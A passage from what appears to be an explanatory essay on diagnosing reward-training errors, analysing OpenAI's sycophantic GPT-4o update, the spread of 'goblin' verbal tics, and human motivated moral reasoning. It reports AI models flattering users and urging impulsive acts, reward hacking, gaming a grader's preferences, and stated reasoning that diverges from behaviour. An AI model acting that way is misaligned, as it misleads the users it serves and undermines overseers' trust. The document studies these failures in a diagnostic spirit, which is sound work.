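Measuring these differences also requires a fairly large test. If the engineer checks each version on 400 tickets, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. Training with different random seeds may add more variation, as it did for the agents that chose between gems and lines, so the engineer should train several copies of each version.

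Correcting a reward can also make it harder to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports experiments in which training on a proxy gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores for the starting model's answers were further apart. It also proves a lower bound on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound becomes ten times as high. Because the variance depends on the starting model, some models can learn from the same reward much faster than others. If the corrected reward seems to achieve little, training may have been too short, so the engineer should check whether the score was still rising when it stopped.

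*Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes a related problem with training a model to treat some mistakes as worse than others. In several applications, models that gave those mistakes more weight during training did worse than models that trained without the weights and took account of them only afterwards, even when the weights counted in the final score. The lane sorter might likewise learn more from equal points for every ticket, with a lower threshold for the fast lane added later. A run with the "correct" five-to-one reward could therefore do worse even if nothing is wrong with the managers' priorities.

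When four full training runs are too expensive, comparing two training methods may hint at how much each error contributes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between answers without building a separate reward model. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with the usual two-stage method, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. If the reward model is too limited to express the true reward but the policy could express the best behaviour, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. If only the policy is limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO. If both are limited, either can do better.

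The two-stage method has another advantage when data are limited. In a case Shi and colleagues constructed, only k of d possible features affect the reward. DPO's error is at least proportional to d, while the error of a suitable reward model is roughly proportional to k log d. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, d is 10,000 and k log d is about 92. If the two-stage method performs better, the reason may therefore be only that preference data are scarce. If DPO performs better even with limited data, the engineer has a better reason to suspect the reward model.

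Larger comparisons usually vary one component at a time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) did this for language models and found that the quality of the preference data mattered most, followed by the training algorithm, the reward model and the choice of training prompts. Such a ranking is useful for planning, but varying one component at a time can't reveal faults that support each other. The ranking also depends on the test, since larger reward models improved mathematics considerably but made little difference to other abilities. A company should measure its skew on the tickets that customers complained about, because each error's share of the skew may be quite different on other data.

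## Diagnosing two ChatGPT failures, flattery and creature words

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users. A year later, the company explained why its models kept mentioning goblins. It described its training in both cases, so an outsider can apply the tests to real products. But the evidence comes from the company that made the mistakes, and nobody outside it can rerun the training.

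### A clear rule against flattery

The update changed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

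OpenAI's written rules already covered flattery. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2025) had published a version of its Model Spec with a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under that section, the model should give the same facts however a user phrases a question, and should give constructive feedback to anyone who asks for a critique. In one example, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku. An acceptable reply praises the poem but mentions that it doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The Model Spec rejects another warm reply because it doesn't mention the pattern.

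OpenAI says that the Model Spec explicitly discourages what the updated model did, so a gap in the written rule didn't cause the failure. Careful readers could still disagree about how much praise is too much.

### A new reward signal

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, not with the Model Spec itself. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. When choosing the signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users.

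The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 3 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 2 points lower on users' clicks. If engineers only add the clicks, the frank reply still wins by 1 point. If they only halve the weight of the primary signal, it wins by 1.5. If they do both, the flattering reply wins by half a point, even though testing each change separately would have revealed no problem.

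OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the clicks as a way to teach its models how to "apply" the Model Spec's principles. Because the clicks were part of the reward, a model that learned to please the people clicking was doing what its training encouraged, even though OpenAI's description makes it sound as if the model misapplied a good principle. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the error was a mismatch between the written rule and the reward, so it was a specification error when judged against the Model Spec. The same reward might have had no error if judged only by what users clicked on.

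The company also says that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback. A click records how someone feels about a reply at the time, and a person who acts on bad advice may not find out that it was bad until much later. Experiments support this explanation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study with 2,405 participants in which validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. The participants weren't rating the April update, so the study shows only that clicks could plausibly reward flattery.

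### Why the trials looked good

OpenAI tested the update on sets of prepared questions before launch, and the results were generally good, but none of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how ordinary tests could miss it. Researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they endorsed false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks held up.

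The company then gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Since the new reward signal came from the same kind of click, the trial wasn't an independent check on it. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

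Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their judgement was more independent because they knew the Model Spec well and weren't just reporting whether they had enjoyed a reply. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

A specification error is the most likely diagnosis, but OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Restoring the old model removed every change at once, so we can't tell from the improvement which change was responsible. OpenAI also saw memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its engineers could have tested the diagnosis by scoring the two haiku replies with the old and new rewards. If the new reward still gave a higher score to the reply that mentioned the syllables, the flattery would have been an application error.

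### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

The creature words took longer to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the investigation back to November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was too familiar with them. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across the word a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming. It hasn't published the original rate, so "goblin" may still have been rare. For example, a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 replies would also be 175%.

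Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among people who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of replies gives the relative rates:

Nerdy replies: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

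all other replies: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

ratio: 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

For example, if ChatGPT had mentioned goblins 300 times in 100,000 replies, Nerdy replies would have contained 80 mentions per 1,000 and other replies about one per 1,000.

The prompt itself invites playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, so a ratio of 78 doesn't by itself show that the reward was at fault. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards directly, using Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

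This is good evidence of a specification error within the Nerdy personality. The designers wanted a playful, wise mentor, but they say they "unknowingly" gave especially high rewards to creature metaphors.

However, OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets the audit used or how large the difference in scores was. Sixteen datasets out of 21 would be 76.2%, and if each dataset were a coin toss, a result at least that high would occur about 1% of the time. With 762 out of 1,000, chance wouldn't be a serious explanation.

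The answers also differed in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised its score. A stricter comparison would replace "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and score it again. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, which suggests that the reward was higher for a style rather than for one word.

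Even careful raters could have missed the problem, because one "little goblin" can be charming. The designers objected to how often goblins appeared, which a reward that scores each answer separately can't measure.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For instance, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 2% to 8% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.025% to 0.1% without it. Mentions would still be 80 times as common with the prompt, so their concentration there isn't evidence that the habit didn't spread.

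The Nerdy reward never scored the ordinary answers, and OpenAI doesn't name any other reward signal that favoured creature words. If the other signals were neutral, the goblins in ordinary answers were an application error, because the model had carried a habit into cases where nothing rewarded it. Ngo's test is to identify what would have prevented a failure, and by that test much of the blame would still fall on the Nerdy reward. OpenAI could address the application error by keeping what the model learns under one prompt from affecting its behaviour under others, or it could correct the reward.

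A controlled experiment shows that a habit can spread in this way. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two small models to say "Goblin" under different system prompts, then tested each copy under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but it stayed mostly contained with some other training prompts.

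The researchers suspected that habits spread more easily from training prompts that leave a model close to its usual state. For four habits, including flattery and reward hacking, they measured how far each of 15 training prompts shifted the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. The further a prompt shifted this activity, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

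By this reasoning, mentions of goblins should have stayed mostly within a distinctive personality like Nerdy. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to say "Goblin" under a playful persona, it did so 61.9 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. But the gap fell to 51.3 points when they first trained the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would by default. A model's earlier training can therefore affect how far a new habit spreads, and OpenAI's models go through many stages of training. The comparison is rough because the small models in the study learned by copying examples of the word, while OpenAI's learned through rewards.

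### GPT-5.5 and reused answers

OpenAI also suggests that a feedback loop contributed. Training rewards playful answers, some of which happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and its later answers may mention goblins even more often.

Suppose 10% of the reused answers come from Nerdy training and 8% of those mention goblins, compared with 0.1% of the rest. Goblins then appear in 0.89% of all the examples. A model that copied this average regardless of the prompt would mention goblins almost nine times as often in ordinary answers as before. Imitation alone would keep the rate at that level. It would keep climbing only if something favoured goblins again in each round, such as the Nerdy reward or how OpenAI chose answers to reuse.

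OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This makes the loop plausible but doesn't show how much of the habit came from those examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused answers kept the Nerdy prompt. That could matter because Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner found that deleting an instruction from the training prompt could make a model cheat without being told to.

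GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy replies from the comparison. The habit therefore no longer depended on anyone selecting Nerdy. The drop in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March is less informative, because mentions would have fallen by about two thirds with no change to the model if former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate.

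However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause. Its training may have included the Nerdy reward as well as the reused answers, so we can't use its behaviour to separate their effects.

The chatbot comparison site Arena confirmed the trend across GPT models in its own traffic, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from just before OpenAI's explanation. The post also reports an hour of mostly failed attempts to bring out the habit with short questions. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. The writer took this as evidence against a cause in the reward training, but one-word answers are a poor test for a habit that appears in metaphors, and OpenAI's explanation soon pointed to that training.

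OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. The language blog Ace Linguist (2026) dates it to the launch of GPT-4o, based on a search of old chats. One person's chats are weak evidence, but if the date is right, the Nerdy reward may have strengthened an existing habit.

### The missing retraining runs

OpenAI reported much more evidence about the creature words than about the flattery:

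| Evidence | Flattery | Creature words |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scores for answers with and without the habit | none reported | compared on the same tasks |
| Frequency of the habit during training | none reported | tracked with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Frequency of the habit in everyday use | no figures reported | compared across models and personalities |
| Retraining with only one cause removed | none reported | none reported |

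One reason for the difference is that a computer can search for the word "goblin". The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* points out that most side effects of a reward won't show up in a single noun. Wu and colleagues note that counting phrases can't measure sycophancy, because someone has to check whether the model's praise or agreement was justified.

The evidence is strongest that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words. The habit probably spread from Nerdy training, since creature mentions rose together with and without the Nerdy prompt, though something else in training could have raised both. The contribution of reused answers is much less certain. The essay goes too far in treating OpenAI's post as confirmation of the whole mechanism.

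OpenAI's repairs don't settle the question either, because the company both removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, either change could be the reason. Running the earlier two-by-two test, with and without each repair, would separate their effects. In one condition, engineers would filter the data but keep the Nerdy reward. If ordinary answers then stay free of goblins, reused answers probably spread the habit. If the goblins return, the habit can spread through reinforcement learning alone.

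Another possible repair is to limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues penalized changes to the model's usual persona during reinforcement learning. In their tests, reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept its accuracy gains. OpenAI hasn't reported trying this on creature words.

For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that it forbade mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Such an instruction can suppress the words without removing the model's habit of using them. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

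## Where the comparison with human moral reasoning holds and fails

OpenAI's written rules barred its models from flattering users, but ChatGPT flattered them anyway. People fail in a similar way when they sincerely accept a good principle but apply it with bias. Psychologists have studied this failing for decades, often by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether people's answers change. Engineers test a reward or a policy the same way. But people and trained systems relate to their rules differently, so the comparison can also lead to the wrong diagnosis.

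### Knowing a rule and applying it

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but doesn't know which meats are light. That person is less likely to keep anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. Aristotle also discusses people who know what they should do but give in to appetite. They can still state the principle, much as a drunk can recite Empedocles, but at that moment they aren't using what they know.

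Kant explains in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) why writing more rules can't close this gap. Suppose the routing guide sends break-ins to security. A clerk still has to decide whether "somebody is in my account" reports a break-in. The managers could add a rule for recognizing break-ins, but the clerk would then have to decide whether the message fits that rule, and the same would be true of every further rule. At some point the clerk needs judgement, which Kant considers a talent that people can practise but that no rule can teach. He adds that a doctor or a judge may know many good rules and still misapply them, because they lack judgement or have had too little practice with real cases.

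A routing guide can't sort tickets by itself either, so the trained policy has to supply something like judgement. Two of the errors it can make resemble the ones Kant explains. A sorter that can't read Portuguese lacks the ability to apply the guide to Portuguese tickets, and a sorter that learned from break-in tickets that all contained the word "hacked" has had the wrong practice.

Neither explanation covers people who could judge a case correctly but would prefer a different answer. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that people who break a moral law usually still want it to hold for everyone else but make an exception for themselves. Much of the psychological research is about exceptions like these.

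### Chip Ellsworth and Tyrone Payton

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues began by asking 238 students which facts about a victim should count when someone decides whether to harm people for a greater good. 87% said race shouldn't count, and 87% said the same about nationality. Liberals and conservatives didn't reliably disagree.

The researchers then had 88 other students judge a man who throws someone in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half read that the victim was Tyrone Payton and that the 100 people belonged to the New York Philharmonic. The others read that the victim was Chip Ellsworth III and that the 100 people belonged to the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested that Tyrone was Black and Chip was White. Liberal students were more willing to justify the killing, and to endorse the general principle of sacrificing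 one innocent person to save many, when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. Uhlmann and colleagues found the same pattern with 176 people and a story about an overcrowded lifeboat, in which only the victim's name changed. They asked some of these people whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, and 92% said no.

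Conservatives also showed a bias when the story was about the Iraq War. In a study of 144 students, they were more willing to accept civilian deaths when an American attack killed Iraqis than when an Iraqi attack killed Americans. Liberals showed no reliable difference in this study.

A fourth experiment was meant to create the motive instead of relying on people's politics. Students who had unscrambled sentences with patriotic words accepted Iraqi deaths more readily than students whose sentences were about multiculturalism, with average scores of 4.17 and 3.59 out of 7. This is the weakest result, because it was barely statistically significant and many experiments with similar word games have failed to replicate.

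Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum (2013), in *Motivated Moral Reasoning*, describe how a motive can affect a moral judgement by changing either how responsible people think someone was or which principle they rely on. The trolley and lifeboat experiments showed the second effect. Saving the most lives and never killing an innocent person are both respectable principles, so no single answer was wrong. But the answers as a group were biased, because the students' choice of principle depended on race, which most people in the survey had said shouldn't count. An engineer looking for a systematic skew may likewise find each decision defensible until someone compares matched cases.

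### A coin that favours the person who flips it

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked people to divide two tasks, in private, between themselves and a stranger they would never meet. One task offered a chance to win $30 in a raffle, and the other was dull and offered nothing. *In a very different voice* (1997) reports that 16 of 20 participants took the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was the moral choice. In the next study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. A fair coin would give at least nine of ten people the better task only about 1% of the time, so some of them must have ignored the result.

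*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reviews the later experiments. People who took the better task after using the coin rated the morality of their choice at 7.11 out of 9, compared with 3.56 for people who took it without using the coin. Labelling the sides of the coin, so that nobody could misread the result, didn't stop the cheating. The researchers secretly watched this version, and even the people they saw cheating rated themselves higher than people who had skipped the coin, at 5.56 against 3.89. Hanging a mirror in the room ended the cheating. But when the researchers used the mirror without mentioning fairness first, some participants decided that giving themselves the better task was the moral thing to do.

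Researchers disagree about whether these people fool themselves. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) found evidence in *Moral Hypocrisy* that people avoid comparing their behaviour with their standards. A later set of three studies with 256 participants, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, found that people would let an apparently fair coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they know what they are doing. A self-deceiver and a deliberate cheat can behave identically here, just as a model whose goal is high scores can behave like one whose goal is to please its user.

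Sie's main objection is that the participants may never have accepted the rule they broke. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to pick up a stranger's groceries and both see an expensive bracelet. A coin toss seems fair here. But if one person gets there first and finds the bracelet alone, they don't owe the next person a chance at it. Participants who get to divide the tasks may see themselves as the person who arrived first, until a researcher suggests that fairness requires a coin toss. There was similar uncertainty about InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, where the diagnosis depended on what the labellers would have preferred. The objection is weaker for people who chose to flip the coin and then ignored the result.

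The experiments were also small. A related study of moral hypocrisy in social groups failed to replicate in 2024, according to FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts.

### Two readings of the same accident

People also interpret fairness in their own favour when no one can easily accuse them of cheating. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which participants had to say how much a person should get for ten hours of work if another person had earned $25 for seven. Pay at the same hourly rate would be $35.71. Participants asked for an average of $35.24 when they had worked the ten hours themselves, but offered only $30.29 when the other person had.

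Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned 98 business students to be the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, predicted what a judge had awarded, and then had 30 minutes to settle. Each side paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. The students earned money or course credit for accurate predictions, so exaggerating didn't help them. Even so, in pairs that got no further instructions, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher on average than defendants did, in a case where the judge had awarded $30,560.

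Random assignment matters because real lawyers can choose their clients. A lawyer who expects to win may have taken the case for that reason, so optimism among real lawyers isn't clear evidence of bias.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews this research and traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeats an earlier experiment in which some people learned their role before reading the evidence and others afterwards. Knowing the role first again made settlements less common, and the self-serving weight people gave to legal arguments explained the whole effect. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication a success, but the effect was much smaller than in the original study, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. The direction of the bias therefore seems better established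 than its size.

### Principles that people hold and rewards that policies don't

A participant who treated Tyrone and Chip differently could have stated the principle that race shouldn't count. The ticket sorter can't state its reward, and the reward has played no part in its decisions since launch, so none of those decisions involved setting aside the rule about break-ins.

This difference is smaller if people's principles don't produce their judgements either. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all of them denied it. In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan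 Haidt argued that most moral judgements work this way, and that people have a quick intuition first and find reasons afterwards. When he and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with no risk of pregnancy and no harm to either, many condemned it because of harms the story ruled out. They often kept to their judgement even after running out of reasons. Uhlmann and colleagues write of a "moral toolbox" from which people pick arguments to support their intuitions.

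But a principle that someone adopts afterwards can still influence what they do next. A person who has said that race doesn't matter has a reason to judge the next case the same way, and other people can hold them to it. The ticket reward has no such influence on live tickets.

A language model with written rules in its prompt is closer to the human case, because the rules are part of what it responds to. An engineer can test whether a rule affects the model's answers by deleting it and running the same cases again. The model quoting a rule isn't enough to show that the rule affected its answer, since a model's written reasoning can have little to do with the answer it gives.

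### Biases with nothing to gain

In the fairness experiments, people leaned towards a raffle ticket, higher pay or a better settlement, and in the political experiments they leaned towards conclusions that suited their values. Anyone who knew what a participant wanted could have predicted the direction of the bias.

Asking who benefits is less useful for the ticket sorter. It gains nothing from sending break-in tickets to general when they lack the word "hacked", and the CoinRun agent lost points by running past the coin. An engineer can explain both failures better by checking which features went together in training.

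Human bias doesn't have to serve an interest either. Shoppers gained nothing by choosing the stockings on the right. The stockings experiment is a closer match than Batson's coin experiment for the small Qwen model that kept choosing option A, and for language model judges that favour the answer presented first.

Some trained models also show a bias that looks more like self-interest. Højmark and colleagues found that later copies of o3 increasingly followed what they had learned about a grader's preferences. They reversed the grader's preference while keeping the programming task the same, much as Babcock and colleagues gave the same evidence to people with opposite stakes. If reversing what the grader rewards also reverses a model's answer, it makes sense to ask about the model's motives, as we would with a person. Otherwise, the engineer should look for some other proxy.

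### Correcting a person and correcting a model

People can notice an inconsistency in their own judgements and revise them. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other. Their answers to the two versions correlated at 0.98, and 24 of the 38 gave identical ratings both times. All of them wrote that race shouldn't matter.

Their consistency didn't remove the bias, however. These are the liberal students' average scores, in standard deviations above or below the average for the whole group, where a higher score means more willingness to sacrifice the victim:

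| Version read first | Score for that version | Score for the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrone is the victim | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Chip is the victim | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The students treated Tyrone and Chip alike, but how they treated both men depended on which name they had read first. To avoid an obvious contradiction, they repeated their first answer, whether or not it was biased. The group was small, but the result is a useful warning about repairs to AI systems, because a system that gives the same answer to both halves of a matched pair may be giving the wrong answer to both.

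Telling people about a bias may also achieve little. Babcock and colleagues report that when they informed disputants about self-serving bias, the disputants expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune. A more specific instruction, to list the weaknesses in their own case, reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions from $21,783 to $4,676. Only one pair out of 23 failed to settle, compared with nine out of 26 without the list, and legal costs per pair fell by about half.

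Other general appeals to morality have done poorly. Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* describes how 19 laboratories, with 4,674 participants, tried and failed to reproduce a famous finding that people cheat less after listing the Ten Commandments. Batson (2008), in *Moral masquerades*, concludes that even imagining oneself in the other person's place has limited effects.

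Correcting a model in conversation is usually even less effective in the long run. Suppose a user points out that a chatbot has advised against reporting a colleague and also against keeping quiet. The chatbot may agree, apologize and give consistent advice for the rest of the chat. But the next conversation starts from the same trained model, so the contradiction will probably return unless the company stores the correction or trains on it. Training the model to describe its rule correctly may not be enough either, because models' stated rules often differ from their behaviour. The engineer should check the advice itself by testing both wordings in separate conversations.

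Models are easier to diagnose than people because they can be restarted with no memory of earlier answers. Someone who has just judged Chip will remember him when judging Tyrone, so Uhlmann and colleagues had to give the two versions to different people to see the bias clearly. They could show that liberals as a group leaned one way, but not that any particular person did. An engineer can give both versions to the same copy of a model hundreds of times and measure that copy's bias.

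### Rules and new cases

A principle such as "break-ins go to security" seems to apply to messages that nobody has written yet, but the sorter's training scores apply only to 50,000 old messages. Those scores fit the "hacked" shortcut as well as they fit the principle.

Wittgenstein gives a reason to doubt that human rules are so different. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can point to the earlier examples, but the pupil's interpretation fits them too.

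In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about addition. He defines an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Every sum they have done fits both "plus" and "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When they now work out 68 + 57, Kripke's sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer instead of 5. Their past answers can't settle the question. Nor can their disposition to say 125, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows what they will say rather than what they should say. Building a machine to do the sum doesn't help, because machines can malfunction, and no one can identify a malfunction without already knowing which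 operation the machine was supposed to perform.

If the sceptic is right, a person's past use of a principle leaves new cases as open as a policy's training record does. But the puzzle applies equally to every rule, so it can't explain why one sorter learned a shortcut and another learned to recognize break-ins. Nearly everyone who has learned addition answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke took Wittgenstein to mean that such agreement within a community is what lets us call an answer right or wrong. Many philosophers reject that interpretation, but agreement among clerks is still a useful sign that the routing guide covers a new ticket.

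A reward function, like a moral principle, can often determine the correct behavior in a new case where the training scores did not, as it did when the coin moved in CoinRun.

### Evolution as an outside criterion

Evolution offers a different comparison with humans. Natural selection favours genes that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not anyone wants reproductive success or has heard of it. The criterion is therefore outside the people it shaped, as the ticket reward is outside the sorter. Wentworth's example of birth control relies on this, and so does *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that introduced the term "inner alignment".

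The comparison with evolution shows more clearly than the one with moral principles how a criterion can shape a system that doesn't pursue it. But evolution had no designer who wanted reproductive success for some further purpose, so it provides no ideal specification. We can sensibly ask whether its "reward" was sound only if someone supplies an intention, such as Wentworth's standard of success in the modern environment.

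The alignment researcher Quintin Pope raised further objections in essays from 2022 and 2023. Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's learning process and built-in rewards, and people then learn most of their particular desires during their lives. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts the policy directly. Pope also argues that people today didn't train in the ancestral environment and then get deployed in the modern one. Someone today who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it and being rewarded. He sees machine training as more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution.

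The amount of feedback differs too. Selection gives roughly one result per life, the number of surviving offspring, while the sorter gets a separate score for each of 50,000 tickets.

Defenders of the comparison can accept all this and still say evolution shows that the resulting aims can differ from the criterion. That claim is reasonable but modest. The CoinRun experiments showed the same possibility in a trained network. Because researchers could move the coin and train again, the experiments are much better evidence about what an engineer should change.

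### Moral competence in language models

Researchers who test the morality of language models now examine the models' reasons as well as their answers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them based on morally relevant considerations.

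The distinction matters most when a system meets new cases. Suppose a hospital uses a model to help allocate organs for transplant, an example from UAB, a co-author's university. The model might match the doctors' decisions on every past case by relying on patients' postcodes, which happened to correlate with medical need at that hospital. It would perform excellently until it was used in another city. Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, and confirmatory ones. A tester could change the postcode and see whether the decision stays the same, then change the medical need and see whether the decision changes.

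Existing tests often don't go this far. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. Matching people is a doubtful standard if the people are biased. A model that matched the liberal students' separate answers about Chip and Tyrone would have learned to count race, which nearly everyone said was irrelevant. Using those answers as a training target would produce a specification error.

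Definitions of competence also differ. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Read literally, that definition would count the transplant model as competent as long as the postcode worked, whereas the definition in the *Nature* paper would not.

Haas and colleagues point out that moral pluralism makes the standard harder to set for systems used around the world. *MoReBench* (2026) tested whether models can reason within five major ethical theories, and found that they favoured some, including forms of utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. *MoReBench* suggests that this may be a side effect of common training methods. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well models reasoned about morality, so a company can't assume that a model good at difficult technical problems will also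 apply its ethical rules well.
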